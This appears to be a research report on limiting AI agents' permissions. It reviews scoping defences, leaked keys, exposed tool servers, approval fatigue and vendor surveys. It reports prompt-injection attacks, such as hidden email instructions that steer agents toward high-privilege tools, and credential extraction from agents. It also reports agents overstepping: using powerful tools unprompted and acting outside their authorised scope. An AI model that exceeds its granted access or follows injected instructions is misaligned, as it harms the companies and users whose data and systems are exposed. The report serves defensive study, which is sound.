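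But 23% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. The 84.4% includes those mistakes, and a system that refused everything would score 100% on the same measure. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026), a paper on how the layout of permission choices affects agents, uses a stricter definition. It counts both refusing necessary access and granting too much as errors, and an agent must choose correctly for every group of permissions.

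Noyan decided in advance that a usable system should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and average at least 90% precision across the permission types, so that few of the permissions it granted would be unnecessary. None of the tested settings met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small model at similar settings. But it granted an unnecessary one in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model.

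Some of the errors came from permissions that were too broad. One permission covered reading any database table, harmless or confidential, and accounted for 34% of the weighted excess access. A company could address this by splitting the permission in two, but a better prediction model would not solve it.

Noyan also tested fixed rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests in the same task. While the prediction was working, these rules removed no further access. When Noyan switched it off, they reduced access by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions. Checking for the combination when the agent tries to use both should avoid blocking most of these tasks, though Noyan did not test this.

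All 600 tasks were harmless, so the study could not measure how often attacks succeed. An attacker who could change the task description might cause the prediction model to grant more permissions. Noyan did not time the system either, but published speeds suggest a delay of at most about a second per task.

MiniScope, which Zhu and colleagues updated in October 2026, calculates permissions instead of predicting them from examples. It uses OAuth's scopes to determine which permissions contain others, assigns weights to them, and chooses the combination with the lowest total weight that covers the task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that there may be more than one smallest combination. Suppose an assistant can find the time of a meeting in either the user's calendar or mailbox. Neither permission contains the other, so least privilege alone does not determine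 which to grant, and someone has to decide which information is more sensitive.

### Removing an action or adding a condition

Companies also extend agents with skills, which are packages of written instructions and sometimes scripts for a particular kind of work. In one real example, a skill records a user's periods of focused work and displays them as a graph. It also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside account on Telegram, a messaging service, and to collect the computer's command history, though neither is needed to produce the graph.

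*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that finds and restricts such actions. The system runs the same task with and without a suspicious action to check whether the action is necessary, and separately checks whether the user's request authorises it. It then rewrites the skill so that the action takes place only when the user's request calls for it, such as when the user asks the agent to send the report.

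The researchers applied this to 95 skills with excessive actions. Across the test tasks, the number of unnecessary or unauthorised actions fell from 472 to 54, and the agents completed all 249 legitimate tasks. When the researchers instead deleted the same actions, the agents completed only 144, because some actions that were excessive in one task were necessary in another.

The conditions in the rewritten skills are partly written instructions, which an agent may overlook. Wu and colleagues attribute some of the remaining 54 actions to this. The rewritten skills reduced the number of distinct excessive actions by 86% to 90% in four commercial coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Analysing and rewriting a skill used about 46,700 tokens (small units of text) on average, and a company has to do this only once for each version of a skill. The researchers did not measure whether the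 rewritten skills slow the agent down when it uses them.

### Telling the agent or taking the access away

Surapani and colleagues recommend evaluating such controls by measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. They note that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate them. The main results are therefore hard to compare directly.

| Control | Effect on risk | Effect on legitimate work | Added cost |
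|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% and from 70.3% to 3.9% | About as useful as before | 6% of rule changes needed approval in one set of tests |
| Risk-aware gating | Attack success from 100% to 0% | All tasks completed | 17% more text than a simpler filter |
| Task-based scoping | Weighted access down 84.4%; no attacks tested | 23% of tasks lacked a needed permission | Delay not measured |
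| SkillScope | Excessive actions from 472 to 54 | All 249 tasks completed | About 46,700 tokens per skill |

An instruction to be careful takes almost no effort to add and usually helps, so a company has little reason to leave it out, but it is weak protection for dangerous tools. Even with the instruction, and with nobody attacking it, Qwen3.5-397B used a high-privilege tool in 53.5% of tasks. A hidden instruction in an email would further push the agent toward using such tools. If the company removes the tool and leaves no other route to it, the agent cannot use it, even if an attacker persuades it to try.

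Removing access blocks legitimate work when the company misjudges what the agent needs. Deleting excessive actions from skills stopped 105 of 249 legitimate tasks, and Noyan's system withheld something necessary in nearly a quarter of tasks. The risk is small for the online shop's refund agent, because its job is known in advance. For a general office assistant, requiring approval for each use of a powerful tool is a sensible compromise if requests are rare enough for someone to read them.

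A refused request might also lead an agent to look for another way to finish the task. ToolPrivBench shows that agents often turn to a more powerful tool after an error, but it tests only temporary faults and excludes messages such as "permission denied" by design. It is therefore unclear whether agents would respond to a refusal the same way. A company that blocks one tool should check which other tools could produce the same result.

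### From the laboratory to an ordinary company

Most of these experiments used simulated tools with prepared answers, whereas a real payments service may take the money and then fail to confirm it, so an agent that follows the advice to retry could pay twice. The attacks were also known in advance. Iyer and Babu wrote both their defence and the attacks against it, and they name testing on AgentDojo as a next step. Even good results on public tests do not show how a control would perform against someone who has studied one company's rules to find a gap.

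The models also change quickly. Parkinson and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write their privilege labels but tested the older Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may show more restraint, so a company would have to test the one it uses. The eight-model experiment cost only about $118 for the five models that the researchers accessed online, and the other three ran on a single laptop.

The larger task for a company would be deciding what its own agents may do. Noyan had a written company policy, 500 labelled tasks for training and rules derived by hand from the policy. For the risk-aware gating system, two people rated the risk of every tool and had to settle disagreements, such as whether writing a draft email counts as low risk. A company would have to do similar work for its own tools and repeat it whenever a supplier adds a function or a department changes how it works.

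Language models can do part of this work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified all 3,264 tools in ToolPrivBench. An independent person checked 150 of them and agreed with its choice between reading, writing and administering in 82% of cases. In a smaller test on two models, most of the benefit remained when the researchers replaced 30% of the cost ratings with random numbers. These results are encouraging for a company without specialists, but the labels were only advice. If software enforces them, one wrong rating can expose a dangerous tool or stop legitimate work.

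None of the studies followed employees who had to work with these controls for months. If an assistant lacked a necessary permission in nearly one in four tasks, staff would probably ask for broader access, and a busy manager might grant it permanently.

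## What logs and scans show about permissions in use

Access that a manager grants in a hurry often stays in place. A company can measure how much has built up by comparing the permissions in its systems with logs of what people did. Outsiders can't read those logs, but they can search public code for keys and settings and contact tool servers on the open internet. None of these methods depends on what managers believe about their agents.

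### Employees' unused permissions

Oso, which sells software for managing permissions, and the data security company Cyera examined the 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers, an average of about 1,500 each. The workers used 4% of these permissions over 90 days, according to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*.

Oso counts a permission as one action on one type of record, such as editing sales opportunities. A worker who can read 500 opportunities and opens one has fully used that permission. The 4% therefore doesn't measure the share of individual records people open. Oso measured that separately and found that workers opened 9% of the sensitive data they could reach.

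The figures in Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) are hard to reconcile. It reports that only 4 in 100 workers did anything in most applications, and that those who did used 17% of their permissions. If everyone held the same number of permissions, overall use would be about 0.7%, not the 4% that the title implies. The figures can all be right if the active workers held roughly a quarter of all permissions, or if a few busy applications raised the total. In the first case, most of the unused access belonged to people who never opened the application, and a company could remove it by closing their accounts.

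A 90-day window can count a permission as unused even when there is good reason to keep it. An accountant may close the books only once a year, and an engineer may go a whole quarter without needing emergency access.

Some of the excess comes from how companies set up their software. Cyera looked at Salesforce, which many companies use for customer records, and found that more than 80% of access came from static profiles. These are large bundles of permissions that tend to grow as a company adds new work. Salesforce recommends minimal profiles with smaller sets of permissions on top. In most of the organisations, about 5% of users were administrators, but in some the share was nearly 30%.

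The study mainly describes people's permissions. Oso's definition of a user also includes services and AI agents, but the results do not report them separately. The warning about agents assumes that companies give them an employee's full access. Oso states that most companies do this by default, and cites a finding from the security company CyberArk that 45% of enterprises apply the same privileged access controls to agents as to people. Using the same controls does not mean giving agents the same access, because a company could require the same approvals for both and still limit its agent to one folder. The assumption holds for an agent that works through an employee's session, but not for one that has its own identity with narrow permissions.

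Oso acknowledges that its data come from companies that already invest in tools to manage access. Other firms may well have more unused access. Both sponsors sell remedies for the problem, and Oso's chief executive, Graham Neray, expected the result. In Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, he recalls promising to shave his head unless users turned out to have far more access than they used.

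Older measurements also found excess permissions, although Oso believed its study was the first of its kind. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft report in which accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a 2022 academic study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs for testing and releasing code. These workflows resemble agents more than employees do, since they run without a person and use whatever access the developer gave them.

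### Agents that nobody switched off

Arrakis Security directly examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days, but these idle agents still had their credentials and connections (Pogorelec, 2026, *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*).

Some agents run only once a quarter, so an agent idle for 60 days may still be in use. A quarterly agent idle for 180 days has missed at least one run, so the 44% is a better estimate of abandoned agents, though it may include a few that run once a year.

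A dormant agent is dangerous mainly if someone else can start it. Unsigned messages from outside the company could start about a quarter of the dormant agents. In some cases, anyone who knew the right web address could start the agent, which would then use its stored credentials.

Arrakis found that 19% of the agents had non-expiring keys or tokens in their settings, a serious fault that most agents did not have. Of the agents connected to a sensitive service, 99.4% had no "verified" protection against data loss on that connection. That figure may overstate the risk, because some agents may have had protection that Arrakis could not confirm, and its list of sensitive services includes marketing platforms.

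Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, says nobody removes an unused agent because in most companies "nobody owns it". Arrakis has a commercial interest in this problem, but the explanation is plausible. BetaNews' *Identity and permissions present a major security challenge* describes a separate report that counted 17 non-human identities, such as service accounts, for every worker. The registry of approved agents that ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend would help if each entry named an owner.

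### Keys in public code

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million passwords, keys and other secrets that developers added to public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The number of commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 43%, so developers leaked slightly fewer secrets per commit. Leaked secrets for AI services rose by 81%, to about 1.28 million.

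GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, also found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. It can't check every kind of secret automatically, so some of the others may work too. GitGuardian partly blames popular set-up guides, which often tell developers to put keys directly into these files.

The damage depends on the type of secret. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), Google API keys made up 19.2% of the working secrets in MCP files, and PostgreSQL connection strings 14%. A connection string usually contains a database's address and password, so someone who finds one may be able to read the company's records without using the agent.

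Agents can also expose keys while they run. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 agent skills and found credential leaks in 520 of them, or 3.1%. Most of the leak patterns came from the ordinary programming habit of having a script print its data, including a key, to find errors. The agent's software then passes the printed text to the model, and anyone who can question the agent may be able to extract the key. A company can therefore unintentionally break the rule that a model should never see credentials.

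GitGuardian's retests are the closest available measure of how long keys stay in use. Of the leaked credentials it confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. These figures cover all kinds of secrets, not only cloud keys. They also cover only leaked ones, so companies that watch their keys closely are probably underrepresented. Still, companies have the most reason to replace leaked keys, and a credential that expired within hours could not have still worked at the first retest.

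GitGuardian found that internal repositories were about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets. It also analysed data from 6,943 machines infected by a malicious program called Shai-Hulud 2 and found 33,185 different secrets, nearly five per machine. More than half of the machines were automated build servers. A coding agent running without a sandbox on a machine like these could probably read many of the same secrets.

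### Tool servers on the open internet

Three studies give very different pictures of how MCP servers check who is calling.

| Source | Servers | No login needed | Static keys | OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 40.55% | 29% | 30.45% |
| Padilla | 414 live servers that underwent full tests | 23% of 464 in one scan | Not counted separately | 8.2% |
| Analysis cited in *Agent Authenticator* | 5,205 open-source servers | 12% | 53% | 8.5% |

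Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest scan of live servers, reported in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They collected 28,715 possible addresses from two search engines for internet-connected systems, sent each one the message that opens an MCP session, and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. When they checked 100 of these by hand, one was a false match, which suggests that few of the others are.

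The 40.55% figure is too high as a measure of the danger to businesses. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of servers without a login, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database that the owner had meant to keep internal. Anyone who could connect could search more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

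Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in Zhou and colleagues' scan. The selection of servers probably explains much of the difference. Padilla did not test servers that answered the opening message with a login error, which excluded many of the better-protected ones. Some of the servers without OAuth used a fixed key, so they were not open to everyone. In the one scan that counted open servers, 106 of 464 let a caller use tools without any credential.

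Padilla scanned again three days later and could no longer find 193 of those 464 servers. Many were probably short-lived experiments, because a company's permanent systems would not normally disappear that quickly.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of published code, not live servers. OAuth's share in that study is low partly because developers run many open-source MCP servers on their own computers, where MCP's rules don't call for OAuth. The 53% figure for static keys is more informative because it shows what a developer installing such a server will often have to supply.

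Using OAuth doesn't guarantee a safe login either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found 325 flaws, with at least one in each server. Strict enterprise access controls kept them from testing another 316. The tested group therefore probably underrepresents well-guarded company systems, and the finding may not hold for all 2,428 servers with OAuth.

### What developers allow in their settings

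Coding agents store some of their permissions in files, which developers sometimes publish. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 such files for Claude Code from public GitHub repositories. Of these, 22.2% let the agent delete files without asking, 19.7% let it send code to GitHub without asking, and 14.5% let it run any Python program. The Python permission is the broadest, because a Python program can also delete files and contact the internet.

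Only 1.1% of the files had a rule that forbade anything. Developers without such a rule still had some protection, because Claude Code by default asked about commands that no rule covered. The figure may also understate how common these rules are, since developers usually keep these files out of shared code and those who published them may be less careful than average.

In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) searched 10,008 public repositories and found that fewer than 1% of 6,145 agent configuration files declared permission limits, compared with 33% of GitHub workflow files. Madatha calls this measure fragile because the software correctly identified only 31 files with limits. Many of the files also contain plain-language instructions, and their owners may have set permissions elsewhere. The evidence of copying is firmer, with 10.1% of the files exactly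 matching files in unrelated repositories. Three quarters of the matching pairs belonged to different organisations, so one careless template can spread widely.

Some developers write their limits into the agent's instructions, but the product often has no way to enforce them. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) compared about 870 security rules from 481 public Claude Code instruction files with the product's built-in controls. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how exact the match had to be. For example, Claude Code can block the command that publishes a software package, but it has no fixed control for "never put customer secrets in logs", because enforcing that rule requires judging what counts as a secret.

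Yan checked whether a control existed, but not whether the developer had turned it on. The study still helps explain why so few settings files contain restrictions. Even a conscientious developer would need to write extra code to enforce most of these rules, and the instruction file doesn't show which rules the software will enforce.

### Do people read approval requests?

The 93% approval rate for Claude Code comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August, Anthropic was reporting 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic can observe these rates because it runs the service, so they describe its own customers.

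Many users also avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and these rules often covered every Python or Node.js program. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave the agent more freedom.

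People may approve nearly every request because they have stopped reading them, or because nearly all of them are harmless. Anthropic's check of its own employees' work supports the second explanation. An automated reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, and Anthropic counted those blocks as false alarms. The sample is limited because Anthropic's engineers know the product well and many of the tool calls would never have triggered a request for approval.

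If 0.4% of requests were dangerous, a perfect human reviewer would approve 99.6% of all requests, and a reviewer who never read any would approve 100%. These rates are too close to show whether a reviewer is reading the requests. Finding out requires testing the reviewer with a request that should be refused.

Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. This decline is good evidence that people pay less attention as requests accumulate.

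The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an employee with access to live customer data, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also used the results to promote its automatic alternative, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the gap is so large that carelessness among paid testers probably does not explain all of it.

Both explanations therefore seem to be right. Most requests are harmless, so people get used to approving them, and many then approve the rare dangerous one too. But Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. A plan gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste, but the figure suggests that they read it. A company may get more careful supervision by asking people to decide on one plan rather than fifty individual commands.

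Anthropic has responded by taking most of these decisions away from users. In auto mode, another language model reviews risky actions before they run. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have used auto mode unless the user or company had chosen another default. In Anthropic's March tests, the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

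### Large and small firms in these data

None of these sources breaks its published results down by company size. Oso, Cyera and Arrakis can see the systems of paying security customers, who probably include few very small businesses. Public code on GitHub mixes company projects with the work of students and hobbyists. An internet scan finds a server's address, but often not who owns it or how many people the owner employs. Comparing Arrakis's 19% of agents with permanent keys to the 53% of open-source servers that rely on static keys would also reveal little about large and small firms, because the first figure covers paying customers' agents and the second covers published software.

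Anthropic's change of default shows that a firm's contract can affect how it supervises agents. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review auto mode, but Anthropic switched over Team customers who had not chosen a setting. If a small firm had no administrator, its approval process could easily have changed without anyone there deciding on it. But a firm does not need a huge workforce to control settings centrally. Garner Health, which has 550 employees, used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all of them.

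## What company surveys report

Logs record what happened in particular systems, but they rarely show what a company meant to allow. Surveys can ask many companies about their rules, their size and their ability to stop an agent. However, each answer comes from one person, who may not know what the whole company does. Companies that sell products for controlling agents also paid for most of the 2026 surveys about them.

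### Who paid and who answered

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, surveyed 202 technology leaders for Cequence, which sells security for agents and APIs (the interfaces through which programs call a service). Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* announced the results. Illumio, which sells network security, published a survey of 1,100 decision-makers. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) and *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) describe that survey.

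In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, presented three surveys, one each with the vendors Zenity, Token Security and Aembit. The alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) covers the Zenity survey. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, paid for that survey and helped write the questionnaire, and the alliance's own staff analysed the answers.

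Teleport, which sells systems for managing identities and access, commissioned Eleven Market Research to interview 205 infrastructure and security leaders, according to its press release (Teleport, 2026). *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a survey by Syskit, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, of 327 people responsible for that software. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) presents answers from 306 heads of security and similar executives. The largest of these surveys, of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives, is by Postman, which makes software for building and testing APIs. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises it.

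| Sponsor | Date | Sample | Size of firms | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cequence | August 2026 | 202 technology leaders | 1,000 or more employees | Do new agents get only the access their task needs? | 33% yes; 94% confident that agents have no excess access |
| Illumio | October 2026 | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Not reported | Can you see and audit every action an agent takes? | 49% yes; 84% claim visibility |
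| Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | Various | Do agents exceed their permissions? | 53% occasionally or sometimes; 8% never |
| Teleport | December 2025 | 205 infrastructure and security leaders | 500 to more than 10,000 employees | Does AI have more access than a person in the same role? | 70% yes |
| Syskit | September 2026 | 327 IT and security decision-makers | 500 or more employees | Did you fully review permissions before deploying AI tools? | 43% yes |
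| Okta | June 2026 | 306 security executives | Not reported | Can you centrally control what agents access? | 46% confident |
| Postman | November 2026 | Nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives | Not reported | How do agents log in? | About a third have their own identity; three in ten use ordinary shared credentials |

The sponsors that give a minimum company size set it at 500 or 1,000 employees. The Zenity survey includes organisations of various sizes, but the alliance's summary does not break down the answers by size. A company of forty people therefore can't tell from these results whether it is typical for its size.

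Some widely repeated figures also don't match what the researchers asked. *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) treats EMA's 33% as a share of agents, but it is a share of respondents, so a company with three agents counts as much as one with three thousand. Cequence made a similar mistake when it announced that 31% of pilot projects had been paused or abandoned. According to the news site TechInformed, EMA had asked what happened to most of the pilots that did not reach production. In response, 19% of respondents said they had paused them indefinitely and 12% said they had dropped them, which doesn't show how many pilots were paused or dropped.

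### Credentials and permissions

EMA's question about new agents comes closest to measuring least privilege. A third of respondents gave new agents only the access their task required, while 38% gave them broad standing permissions that they reviewed periodically. The rest chose other answers, including broad access that the company rarely or never reviewed.

More companies give agents separate identities than give them narrow access. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports EMA figures showing that 54.5% of companies required a unique identity for every agent and enforced the rule. Another 32.2% had the rule but enforced it inconsistently. Only 32.7% followed least privilege, which means limiting each new agent to the access it needs, so at least 21.8% enforced unique identities without limiting access in this way.

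Postman's results look worse than EMA's, with only about a third of companies giving agents their own identity. About four in ten respondents had not decided how to handle agents' credentials and identity. But only a quarter of the organisations had agents calling their APIs in live systems, so many of the undecided may have had no urgent need to choose. EMA, by contrast, surveyed only firms that were deploying or evaluating agents. It also asked technology leaders about a company requirement, whereas Postman's respondents included developers, who may know better how the agents actually log in.

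| Survey | Practice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Okta | Shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions | 21% |
| Okta | Each team manages its own agents as it sees fit | 20% |
| Postman | Agents use the same credentials as any other program | About 30% |
| Syskit | An agent inherits all permissions of the person who deployed it | 9% |
| EMA | Agents share or inherit credentials from users or service accounts | 3% |

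The low figures from EMA and Syskit do not necessarily conflict with the higher ones. A company may have a rule requiring unique identities, not enforce it, and have some agents that use shared keys. An EMA respondent there would probably still choose the answer about weak enforcement. Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026), which covers the survey with Aembit, reports that only 18% base an agent's access on the agent's own permissions. Access more often depends on fixed automation rules, the person making the request, or a shared account. Basing access on the person's rights is a mistake only if the agent gets all of them.

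Postman also found that better-organised companies do not always have safer logins. Among companies that design their APIs before the software around them, 43.2% let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that do not work this way at all. The API-first companies were also more likely to list their agents, name an owner for each and give every agent an identity. They run many more agents, so they have more chances both to share credentials and to adopt these controls. Postman cautions that this is a correlation, and that executives and directors, who may not know their teams' daily habits, are overrepresented in the API-first group.

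In Teleport's survey, 67% of organisations reported relying heavily on fixed passwords, API keys and long-lived tokens. None of the survey sponsors published figures on how long agents' tokens last, so there is no survey evidence on how many companies use credentials that expire within minutes or hours.

### Reviews before and after launch

Syskit found that 43% of organisations had completed a thorough review of permissions before deploying an AI tool such as Microsoft's Copilot. The others had done a partial review or none. The review matters because these tools find files through existing permissions, including ones granted by mistake years ago. In the same survey, 33% had files shared with "Everyone", and 35% reported that former employees' files were still available to active users. Copilot can find such files in a search, even if an employee might never have come across them.

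Many companies also have no written rules against which to review agents' access. Only 22% of Syskit's respondents had a formal policy on what agents may access. In the Zenity survey, 31% had formally adopted a policy on using agents, though such a policy need not list any permissions. In Check Point's *Cloud Security, 2026* (2026), only 14% of respondents had AI security policies that they both enforced and audited.

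Once an agent is running, most companies check its permissions on a schedule or not at all. EMA found that 34% check authorisation when an agent attempts an action, as ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend. Another 38% rely on periodic policy reviews, and 21% on permissions that stay with the agent. If the online shop reviewed its refund agent every quarter, an unnecessary permission could go unnoticed for three months.

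Companies give somewhat more attention to connections with outside tools. Dasher (2026), in *Agents Without Guardrails*, reports that 56.4% of EMA's respondents limit agents to an approved list of connections through the Model Context Protocol. Only 49% of those have a dedicated team that regularly maintains and audits the list, so about 28% of all respondents have both the list and the team. Another 14% of respondents allow connections without restriction.

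Few companies have a process for retiring agents (9% in Postman's survey). This is consistent with what Arrakis found in its customers' systems, where idle agents still had their credentials. Unclear ownership probably contributes. In the Zenity survey, only 15% of respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

### Isolation

None of these sponsors published the share of companies that run agents in a sandbox. Illumio came closest by asking about network segmentation, which divides a company's network into parts so that a program in one part cannot freely reach the others. Only 27% of respondents thought the most advanced AI had made segmentation more important. That figure does not show how many companies use segmentation, because a bank that divided its network years ago could reasonably answer that nothing had changed.

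Illumio also asked respondents to name their two main controls for AI. Containment outside the AI system ranked near the top, along with human oversight and guardrails (instructions and constraints built into the AI). Defining an agent's permitted actions came last, at 25%. That figure may understate how many companies do so, because respondents could choose only two answers, and a company with a detailed list of permitted actions might still consider human oversight and containment more important. "Containment" could also mean anything from a virtual machine to a firewall.

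The only usage figure for sandboxes is Cursor's, which counts requests in one product and does not show how many companies require a sandbox. A useful survey would have to ask which files and addresses an agent can reach, and whether its users can turn those limits off.

### Logs that can answer a question

About half of companies have trouble reconstructing what an agent did. In Illumio's survey, 49% could fully see and audit every action. EMA found that 46% could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days. A third vendor, Palo Alto Networks, found that 40% of organisations struggle to retrace agents' actions (Pogorelec, 2026, *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions*). Because different questions produced similar answers, the result is unlikely to be due to one badly worded question.

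The surveys show little sign of quick improvement. Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* describes a 2025 survey by SailPoint, an identity-security vendor, in which 52% of respondents said their companies could track and audit all the data that agents used or shared. Illumio's figure a year later was similar, at 49%. The two surveys had different respondents and slightly different questions, so the small difference is not evidence of a decline.

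Many logs also don't show clearly whether an agent or an employee took an action. In the survey with Aembit, 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. Some of the 49% who told Illumio that they could audit every action may have the same problem.

In Syskit's survey, 83% of respondents claimed to know exactly who had access to sensitive data at any moment, but only 4% could give an outside auditor a complete report within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer. A company that knows the answer may still need more than an hour to export and check it, but a delay of a day or longer is harder to explain. The question covers people's access as well as agents', but an agent in Microsoft 365 works with the same permissions.

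The published results do not cover whether an agent can alter its own log, or how long companies keep the records.

### How fast a company can stop an agent

EMA found that 32% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes. Another 55% might take hours to detect one and needed manual steps to contain it. Okta asked security executives about revoking an agent's access and got similar answers, with 26% able to do so within minutes and 55% within hours. About 5% could not identify or stop a rogue agent.

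Other vendors report slower times. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), written for Zenity, found that detection and response took five hours or longer at 58% of organisations. The security vendor Trellix surveyed 600 heads of security and found an average of 15 hours, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*. These times include noticing the problem, whereas Okta's question on revocation covers what happens once the company knows about it. A few companies that take days can also raise an average.

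Even five hours is long for software, since an agent making one request a second could make 18,000 requests in that time.

Few companies automatically block an action when an agent exceeds its scope. In the survey for Token Security, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 11% do, while 38% require human approval and 24% require a log entry. More than 11% of companies therefore have some protection, because requiring approval also stops an action, at least temporarily, though logging does not.

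Okta reports that companies with more mature governance respond faster. Half of the companies that rated their own governance "advanced" said they could revoke access within minutes, compared with 26% overall. But Okta defined the advanced level as having "automated, real-time access controls" and continuous monitoring, so companies that chose it would be expected to report fast revocation too. The comparison shows that respondents answered fairly consistently, but it is poor evidence that buying a governance product would speed up a company's response.

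### What counts as an incident

The share of companies with an incident ranges from 29% to 95%, depending mainly on what the sponsor counted.

| Survey | What counted | Share of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Trellix | "Insider risk" from AI agents | 95% |
| Illumio | An AI-related security issue or warning sign | 76% |
| EMA | An agent acting outside its intended scope or authorised access, including near misses | 65% |
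| Token Security | An incident related to an AI agent | 65% |
| Teleport | A confirmed or suspected AI-related incident | 59% |
| Zenity | A security incident involving an AI agent | 47% |
| Teleport | A confirmed AI-related incident | 35% |
| EMA | An out-of-scope action with measurable impact | 29% |

The most common issue in Illumio's survey, reported by 35% of respondents, was an AI recommendation that would have created a security risk if followed. A chatbot without access to any system can give bad advice, so this answer does not show that an agent had too many permissions. About a quarter of respondents reported each of three more relevant problems: an agent connecting to a system without approval, AI accessing data it shouldn't have, and AI taking or triggering an unauthorised action.

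EMA's widely quoted 65% combines the 29% of companies that had a measurable impact with the 36% that caught the problem in time. The impact could be a data leak, a financial loss, an interruption or damage to the company's reputation. The report does not break the cases down by type or severity, so the 29% might include both a wrong £40 refund and the loss of a customer database.

The two Cloud Security Alliance surveys show how unstable these numbers are. The organisation surveyed IT and security professionals for Zenity and for Token Security and published the results within a week. One survey found that 47% had an incident in the past year, and the other found 65%. Zenity's sample was 445 people, and IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026) gives Token Security's as 418. Chance alone would very rarely produce an 18-point difference between samples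 of this size. The wording probably explains part of it, since "security incident" is a narrower term than "incident", and the two surveys may have attracted different kinds of companies.

Sponsors can also overstate survey results. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, described scope violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently because only 8% of respondents said that agents never exceed their permissions. But only 53% reported that agents do so "occasionally or sometimes". The remaining respondents may have answered "rarely", which few people would call routine, or been unsure.

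The meaning of "agent" also varies between surveys. Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) covers "AI in infrastructure", which includes agents but also compliance automation and ChatOps (running technical systems from a chat window). Some of these tools follow fixed steps, so they would not qualify as agents.

### Does excess access cause 4.5 times as many incidents?

Teleport's best-known finding is that companies with over-privileged AI have 4.5 times the incident rate of those with least privilege. *2026 Research* (Pitts, 2026) gives the underlying rates as 76% and 17%, which are the shares of companies that had at least one incident. A company with twenty incidents counts the same as a company with one, so the result doesn't support Teleport's statement that over-privileged enterprises experience "4.5x more security incidents".

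The rates also include incidents that companies only suspected. In Teleport's comparison of credentials, 67% of companies relied heavily on static credentials, and 67% of those had an incident. Companies that fit both descriptions make up about 45% of the sample, but only 35% of the sample had a confirmed incident. Whether a company suspects AI after an unexplained failure may depend on how much access it knows the AI had.

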